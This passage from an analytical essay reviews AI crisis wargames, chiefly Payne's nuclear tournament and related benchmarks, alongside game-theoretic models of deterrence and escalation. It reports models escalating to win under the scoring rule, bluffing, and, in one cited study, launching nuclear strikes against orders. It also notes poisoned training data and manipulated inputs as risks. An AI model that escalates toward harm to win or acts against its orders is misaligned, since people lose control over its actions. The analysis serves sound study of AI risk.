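Threats more often led to further escalation than to compliance. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne's main text gives 18 percent, but the appendix gives 4 of 28, or 14 percent. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's shorter account for general readers, uses the 25 percent figure for tactical weapons use, which makes such strikes look more effective than they were.

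Verbal threats were followed by de-escalation about as often as nuclear-level actions in general were. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of the 285 statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall figure mostly reflects how opponents treated one model with a reputation for bluffing. To know whether threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

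Payne's claim that high mutual credibility sped up conflict has even less evidence behind it. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached the nuclear options by turn 4 and ended the game by turn 7. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear options on the first turn. These were single games in three different scenarios, so they can't isolate the effect of credibility. They fit Payne's more modest point that the effect depends on what a side is believed to be committed to. Opponents believed GPT-5.2 would do what it said, but without a deadline it usually announced restraint, which invited them to push further.

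In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 percent of their choices).

### What the rules of the game rewarded

The scoring rule makes the lack of concessions less surprising. A side loses territory whenever its action has a lower number than its opponent's, so a concession gives the opponent an advantage and gains nothing in return. In one game, Claude was almost 4 points behind its copy and close to defeat. Two turns later, it threatened to destroy cities, an action numbered 850, while its copy chose one numbered 350. Claude won with a lead of 5 points.

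Nuclear combat also destroys forces on both sides, and strategic threats count for less in the scoring until someone has used a nuclear weapon. But the scoring ignores deaths, and only the balance of territory determines the winner. An agent that cared only about winning would have good reason to escalate further than it expects its opponent to. Escalation can therefore come from ordinary best-response reasoning, and the restraint that GPT-5.2 showed without a deadline has to come from something other than the score.

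In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a crisis game they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players set their own agendas, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

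This suggests that objectives matter a great deal, but it doesn't cleanly refute Payne. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. They say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objectives and the format of the moves separately. That would be a better test than repeating Payne's tournament, which could reproduce the same bias more precisely.

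The accidents in Payne's simulation also make the results look more aggressive, most clearly in the three full nuclear wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000. A LessWrong post with the sarcastic title *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents only escalate, and that Payne's totals combine them with the models' own choices. This is a fair criticism of Payne's statement that GPT "proved willing" to reach 1,000, though even 725 means several nuclear strikes.

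Much of the news coverage focused on Payne's finding that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use. That figure counts games in which at least one action reached 450, so it doesn't measure how often the models chose such actions. According to the post, even the most aggressive model did so in at most 11 percent of its actions. The threshold also includes the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats.

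In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look for the reason models fail to de-escalate in their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it, while officials tend to express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. That is a serious objection to using such games to predict human wars, but it matters much less for predicting how two AI systems would treat each other.

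### The same models in other studies

Earlier work had found that language models tend to escalate. In Rivera and colleagues' 2024 simulation, the same model ran all eight invented nations in each game. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most escalatory was the only one that hadn't been trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. This fits Payne's suggestion that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint, which Payne could not test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

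Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. This summary comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2.

Jensen and colleagues asked language models for recommendations in 76 escalation scenarios, with no opponent and no score. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points. Payne found a much larger change under deadlines, but the sentences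 added here didn't include a deadline or imminent defeat.

The benchmark also shows that a single game reveals little about a model. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of Payne's games might therefore have ended differently on a second run.

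*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found nearly the opposite of the benchmark's result. Touchent gave nine models a fixed record of nine rounds between two invented countries and asked them to choose one country's move in the tenth and last round. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and the other couldn't retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent described this as an academic game and said that the leadership expected a win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version, even when its side was already winning by a wide margin.

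| Setup | Opponent | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Another model | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Another model | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 450 or above in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Recommend one course of action | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Fixed record, no retaliation possible | Win in the final round | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

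The rows count different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a single label such as "restrained" or "hawkish" would not predict GPT-5.2's behavior in all four. To predict it, a rival would have to know what objective the model's operators had given it, how much time it had left and what it expected to happen if it struck. Newer versions have since superseded all three of Payne's models and could respond differently to these conditions.

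A model's decision to launch can depend on influences that would be almost impossible for a rival to observe, such as the language the model reasons in. In the version of Touchent's game where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. To find the cause, Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction about which language to reason in. Claude then launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The models that launched almost every time in English showed little or no such effect. But if a model launches less consistently, a rival with a complete record of its past moves could still mispredict its next move because the operators had changed the language of its private reasoning.

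## What mutual modeling means for deterrence

A threat deters only if the other side takes it into account, so deterrence requires some modeling of the opponent. But further steps of reasoning can expose a threat as empty or lead two peaceful states to attack each other.

### How much modeling a threat needs

Suppose an attacker gains 2 if its attack goes unanswered, loses 5 if it is punished, and gets 0 if it doesn't attack. If it expects punishment with probability R, attacking has an expected payoff of 2(1 − R) − 5R, or 2 − 7R, so it attacks if R is below 2/7, about 29 percent. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) gives the general threshold as B/(B + C), where B is the gain and C the loss. In its model, an alliance's decision procedure fixes the response in advance, and only the attacker makes a strategic choice. Deterrence can therefore work when the attacker forecasts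 the response, even if the defender does no reasoning.

A threat cannot deter an attacker that ignores the defender's reply, because the attacker expects a gain of 2 regardless of the threat. A naive learner might eventually learn from being punished, but it would have to attack first. Against such agents, a defender has to make the attack itself fail.

A defender that wants to know whether its threat is working needs one more layer, a model of what the attacker believes. If the defender would respond half the time but the attacker puts the chance at 20 percent, attacking looks worth 0.6 to the attacker, although its true value is −1.5. Raising the real chance to 80 percent doesn't change the attacker's decision if the attacker doesn't notice.

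If the attacker reasons a step further, it may see that the defender would be worse off carrying out its threat, and stop believing the threat. The defender then has to commit to responding and make that commitment visible.

The threshold also depends on how bad staying out is for the attacker. If staying out is worth −3 because the attacker is about to lose a war, it attacks whenever R is below 5/7. A threat that worked for months can therefore fail at a deadline, as happened in Payne's games.

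Prompting language models to reason further can also make them less cooperative. In *K-Level Reasoning*, two models prompted to reason at level 1 cooperated in all ten of their prisoner's dilemma games, while two at level 3 betrayed each other in all ten. When level 1 met level 4, the level-1 model always cooperated and the other always betrayed it. The prompts may have made the models more calculating. Better forecasts of the opponent's move can't explain the change, because betrayal is the best choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma whatever the opponent does.

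### Reciprocal fear

In the earlier assurance game example, one side saw a 10 percent chance that the other was aggressive and a 25 percent chance that it was peaceful but would strike out of fear. Together these made striking first the better choice. Schelling (1980), in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), asks whether rational players could arrive at the 25 percent estimate. They could estimate a separate probability for each level of "he thinks I think", but nothing in the game generates those estimates, so each would be a new guess.

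Schelling therefore assumed that both sides know the basic chance of an unprovoked attack, whether from irrationality, hidden aims or accident. He also assumed that rational players choose peace if both can see that it is the best outcome for both. With the assurance payoffs, holding is better if the chance of an unprovoked attack is below one-third. If both sides know that it is 10 percent, neither has a reason to strike in self-defense and each can see that the other has none, so the extra 25 percent has no basis. If the chance is 40 percent for one side, its opponent strikes preemptively, and it foresees this and strikes too. Fear of the other side's fear therefore doesn't produce intermediate chances of a deliberate strike, since either both sides strike on purpose or neither does.

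Fear builds up between two sides if it directly changes how likely each is to attack, rather than being a factor in choosing the best action. Schelling's example is an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more nervous. Military warning systems can produce the same effect without panic. A commander who fears an attack sets the system to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance of a false alarm and gives the other side more to fear.

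Suppose each side would attack by mistake 5 percent of the time if it felt perfectly safe, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack. Both sides' chances of attacking then settle at 10 percent. If the rise is 0.85 of a point instead, they settle at one-third, the critical risk in the assurance game. Any greater sensitivity would give both sides a reason to strike deliberately.

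This matters for AI because a language model that gives different answers to the same prompt has a probability of attacking, which a more alarming prompt can raise. In this way it is more like the nervous householder than Schelling's rational player. A model also needs very little recursive reasoning to attack. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which describes Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation simulation, quotes GPT-3.5's reasoning before it launched a full nuclear attack. In the quoted passage, GPT-3.5 wrote that a rival's new nuclear capability threatened its security, but didn't consider what the rival feared.

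### When confirmations are not enough

Schelling's peaceful outcome depends on *common knowledge*, which means that both sides know the odds, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a large but finite number of these layers can have a very different effect from common knowledge. In the paper, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. The following version adapts this setup to a crisis.

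Half the time the two sides are in the assurance game. Otherwise they are in a hostile situation where striking is clearly best whatever the other side does. Only side A learns which situation they are in. If they are in the assurance game, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which has a 1 percent chance of happening to each message.

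- If B receives nothing, there is a 99 percent chance that the situation is hostile, so B strikes.
- If A sends its notice and hears nothing back, either the notice or the reply was lost. The first is slightly more likely, so A puts the chance that B will strike at just over one-half. Holding requires two-thirds confidence that B will hold, so A strikes.
- If B receives the notice but no answer to its confirmation, it makes the same calculation about A, and strikes.

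The same argument holds for any number of messages. Even after 50 confirmations, the two sides still strike, although they both know that peace would be better for them and each has dozens of layers of knowledge about what the other knows.

Agents that reason less deeply would do better. Suppose each starts by assuming that the other will hold once it knows the situation is safe. Each further step of reasoning then raises the number of confirmations they need by at most one, so two agents that stop after five steps would hold if they had exchanged 20 confirmations. Peace could also survive if the payoffs were such that holding required only 40 percent confidence, because A could then hold even without a reply.

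### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

Small disagreements about the payoffs, a more general problem than lost messages, have a similar effect. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies two-player, two-action games in which each player observes the payoffs with a little noise. As the noise vanishes, repeatedly eliminating actions that can't be best leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the assurance game is war.

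To see why, add an uncertain bonus *v* to the payoff from holding, whatever the other side does. Its true value is zero, but each side has only its own estimate, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A side that expects the other to hold with probability *q* gets 4*q* + *v* from holding and *q* + 2 from striking. Whatever *q* is, striking is best if *v* is below −1 and holding is best if *v* is above 2.

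Suppose each side holds only when its estimate is above some cutoff. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff sees a 50 percent chance that the other side's is higher, so holding is worth 2 + *v* and striking is worth 2.5. These are equal when *v* is 0.5, so that is the cutoff. Since the true value is zero, both sides almost certainly strike, even though each is almost certain that both would be better off at peace.

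The table shows how the cutoff rises if level 0 always holds.

| Level | Strikes if its estimate of *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.79 |
| 3 | −0.63 |
| 5 | −0.38 |
| 7 | −0.19 |
| 9 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

A level-1 agent strikes only if striking is better even against a side that holds. A level-2 agent has to allow for a level-1 opponent with a slightly lower estimate than its own, a level-3 agent has to allow for a level-2 opponent, and so on. An agent with an accurate estimate of zero holds at level 9 and strikes at level 10. With errors a tenth as large, the switch to striking takes about 80 levels. Better information therefore protects agents that reason to a fixed depth, but not agents that reason to unlimited depth.

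This protection disappears if level 0 instead chooses at random, because level 1 then already uses the cutoff of 0.5, and so does every level above it. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that unlimited reasoning leads to the same choice as treating the other side's action as a coin toss and picking the best response. Two shallow agents that start from a neutral guess can therefore end up at war just as two perfect reasoners can.

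These results depend on the sides having private estimates. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin discuss the criticism that public information can restore multiple equilibria. If both sides see the same reliable report about the stakes, and each knows that the other sees it, peace may again be an equilibrium. War may be one too, so the two sides still need a reason to expect peace.

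### Rare aggressors and better weapons

In these examples, both sides have the same payoffs and disagree only slightly about them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead assumes that each government's willingness to arm is private and unrelated to the other's. Most governments prefer that nobody arms, but a few would arm whatever the other side did.

Suppose 2 percent of governments always arm. Another 4 percent tolerate less than a 2 percent risk that their rival will arm, so they arm too. The risk is now 6 percent, which is too high for a further group. If this repeats until every government arms, an arms race is certain, even though almost no government wanted one. This requires governments to differ widely in how much risk they tolerate. With the fixed assurance payoffs, every peaceful side tolerates up to a one-third risk, so the 2 percent of aggressors don't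 cause any other government to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if the aggressors are rare enough. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful. But a fairly tough government, which wants to match whatever its rival does, cares most about avoiding a mismatch. It sends a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty. Very tough and peaceful governments both send a dovish message. The messages therefore carry some information, which lets the peaceful governments avoid an arms race.

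Talking can't prevent attacks caused by false alarms, though. Baliga and Sjöström also say their results on communication don't apply to decisions about war if the advantage of striking first is large. A dovish message may also be a lie. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain, which he did not intend to respect.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, apply global games to an ongoing relationship between two armed groups. With complete information, peace can last if neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. With slightly different private information, that isn't enough. If the sides are equally strong, peace survives only if

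*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*

Here *V* is the value of lasting peace, *F* the payoff from striking first, *S* the payoff from being struck while peaceful, and *W* the payoff if both strike. The left side is what an attacker gives up by ending the peace, and the right side is what a victim would have saved by attacking too. The middle row of the table uses the assurance payoffs, and the other two rows use payoffs invented for comparison.

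| Weapons | *V* | *F* | *S* | *W* | *V* − *F* | *W* − *S* | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Very destructive | 4 | −8 | −10 | −9 | 12 | 1 | Yes |

More weapons make an attack on a peaceful opponent less attractive in every row, as the usual theory of deterrence predicts. But medium weapons also make it much worse to be the side that waited. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this may explain why nuclear weapons helped keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles have fueled civil wars in Africa. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), reports the same pattern and also finds that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has less to fear and the weaker side has less to gain from striking first.

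The same condition helps assess military uses of AI. A system that finds hidden missile launchers raises *F* and lowers *S*, and both changes weaken peace. A system that helps a state survive a surprise attack raises *S*, which makes waiting safer. This reasoning applies to assurance games but not to chicken, where fear of an attack is a reason to back down.

### What analysts expect from AI

The optimistic argument is that AI systems that model each other well will recognize real threats and have less reason to test them. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which Payne cites, suggests that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them. An automated response works like the locked steering wheel in chicken. But Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed people, so their results may not apply to an opposing AI.

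Other analysts expect AI to make deterrence less stable. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Wong and colleagues call the work exploratory, and one wargame can't show how often such escalation would happen. Payne also cites a 2023 argument by Johnson that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling that stability depends on.

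Schelling's analysis suggests one way that speed could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two sides take turns deciding whether to attack, and each has a small chance of attacking by mistake on every turn. In the assurance game, striking first guarantees a payoff of 3, while waiting yields 4 if the other side never strikes and 0 if it does. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the total chance of a later strike is below one-quarter. With a 2 percent chance of a mistake per turn, the total passes that limit at 15 turns, and whoever moves first should attack immediately. A faster system that fits more decisions into a crisis would be more dangerous if each decision carries its own risk of error, but the number of turns makes no difference if the risk is per day.

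An adversary may also interfere with the model itself. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reports that many experts worried that even a very capable AI could be vulnerable to hacking, poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. Even a perfectly clear threat would fail to deter an AI that a third party had fed false information.

Some evidence weighs against expecting large effects from AI alone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized crisis simulations from 2023 in which varying a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. But these games explored how people deal with uncertainty about a rival's AI, so they don't show how two AI systems would treat each other. RAND's *Disrupting Deterrence* concludes that single technologies usually enable deterrence failures without being their main cause, and that the greatest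 risk comes from several technologies together.

The optimists and the pessimists could each be right about different crises. Clear threats help against an opponent that wants to attack and must be convinced it will be punished. They help much less in an assurance game, where the other side strikes because it is afraid, and a more convincing threat may frighten it further.

No published study appears to have tested level-k reasoning in deterrence between two AI systems. Aref and colleagues' simulated cyberattack is probably the closest formal model, but it pits an automated attacker against a defender that represents a human, and it assumes the defender is more sophisticated. Earlier models of attacks on control systems and power grids, such as those in *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013) and *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), also concern human decision-making.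 Payne's games do involve two AI systems and threats, but they don't measure how many steps of reasoning each model uses. The level-by-level results for deterrence are therefore calculations that nobody has yet checked against real systems.

### Remedies and what they cost

A defender could publish a simple rule for when it will respond. An attacker that believes the rule can work out the chance of punishment without modeling the defender's reasoning, but it also learns exactly how far it can go without triggering a response. The defender could discourage small incursions by threatening a small chance of a full response. If the attacker gains 0.2 from an incursion and loses 5 when punished, a chance of about 4 percent is enough. The defender would then risk a war over every minor incident, including honest mistakes.

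Rivals also need a way to check that a published rule is the one in use. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell apart two missiles that looked identical. No comparable test exists for AI systems. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing, but it can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Schelling saw the same difficulty with warning systems, where a rival can inspect the radar but not the instructions about how long to wait for certainty.

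Capping the depth of reasoning would keep the peace in some of the examples above. Two agents limited to nine levels hold in the global game if each starts by expecting the other to hold. In the assurance game, an opponent that reasons more deeply has no reason to exploit such an agent, because the best response to holding is to hold. But an aggressor would exploit a capped agent, and a raider would exploit a capped guard. The cap is also useless if the agent starts by expecting the other to choose by coin toss, so designers would have to choose the anchor as carefully as the depth.

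Slower or staggered updating can keep two systems from switching at the same time, the way the drivers in chicken do. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) applies this idea to aircraft that detect a conflict. In one version, a random draw picks one aircraft to change its level of reasoning. The same draw would make one of two level-2 drivers swerve. Aircraft in a shared airspace can agree on such a draw, but rival states would have to trust whoever ran it. Waiting also leaves a side worse off if an attack is under way. In the assurance game, the side that waits gets 0 instead of 2.

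Another option is a policy that works reasonably well against opponents of many reasoning depths. Li and colleagues' self-driving car does not commit to one level for this reason. A defender could similarly allow for attackers that misjudge it. If some attackers perceive only half the true chance of punishment, the defender has to respond at least 4/7 of the time instead of 2/7 to deter them. This deters more attackers but doubles the chance of retaliation after an accident or a mistaken report. It also does not deter an attacker that ignores the defender's response.

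A system could also refuse to cooperate when its opponent's behavior no longer fits any model it has, as Alon and colleagues' agents do. That limits what an opponent that reasons at a deeper level can gain by deception, but it also produces false alarms. If both sides follow this rule, one side's refusal may look like an anomaly to the other and lead it to refuse too. In that case, a refusal that only breaks off negotiations would do far less damage than one that puts forces on alert.

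Making surprise attacks less effective is the remedy with the strongest theoretical support. Suppose a surprise attack in the assurance game succeeds with probability *Q* and otherwise has the same result as both sides striking. Attacking a peaceful opponent is then worth 2 + *Q*, and being attacked while peaceful is worth 2 − 2*Q*. Under Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition, peace survives slight uncertainty if *Q* is below two-thirds. This remedy works at any depth of reasoning because it changes the payoffs that agents at every level respond to.

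Schelling even suggested that a state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, comparing this to a business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault. Doing so would weaken the state's own position if war came anyway. Better warning can also backfire, since making real attacks easier to detect may lead a state to set its system so sensitively that false alarms become more common.
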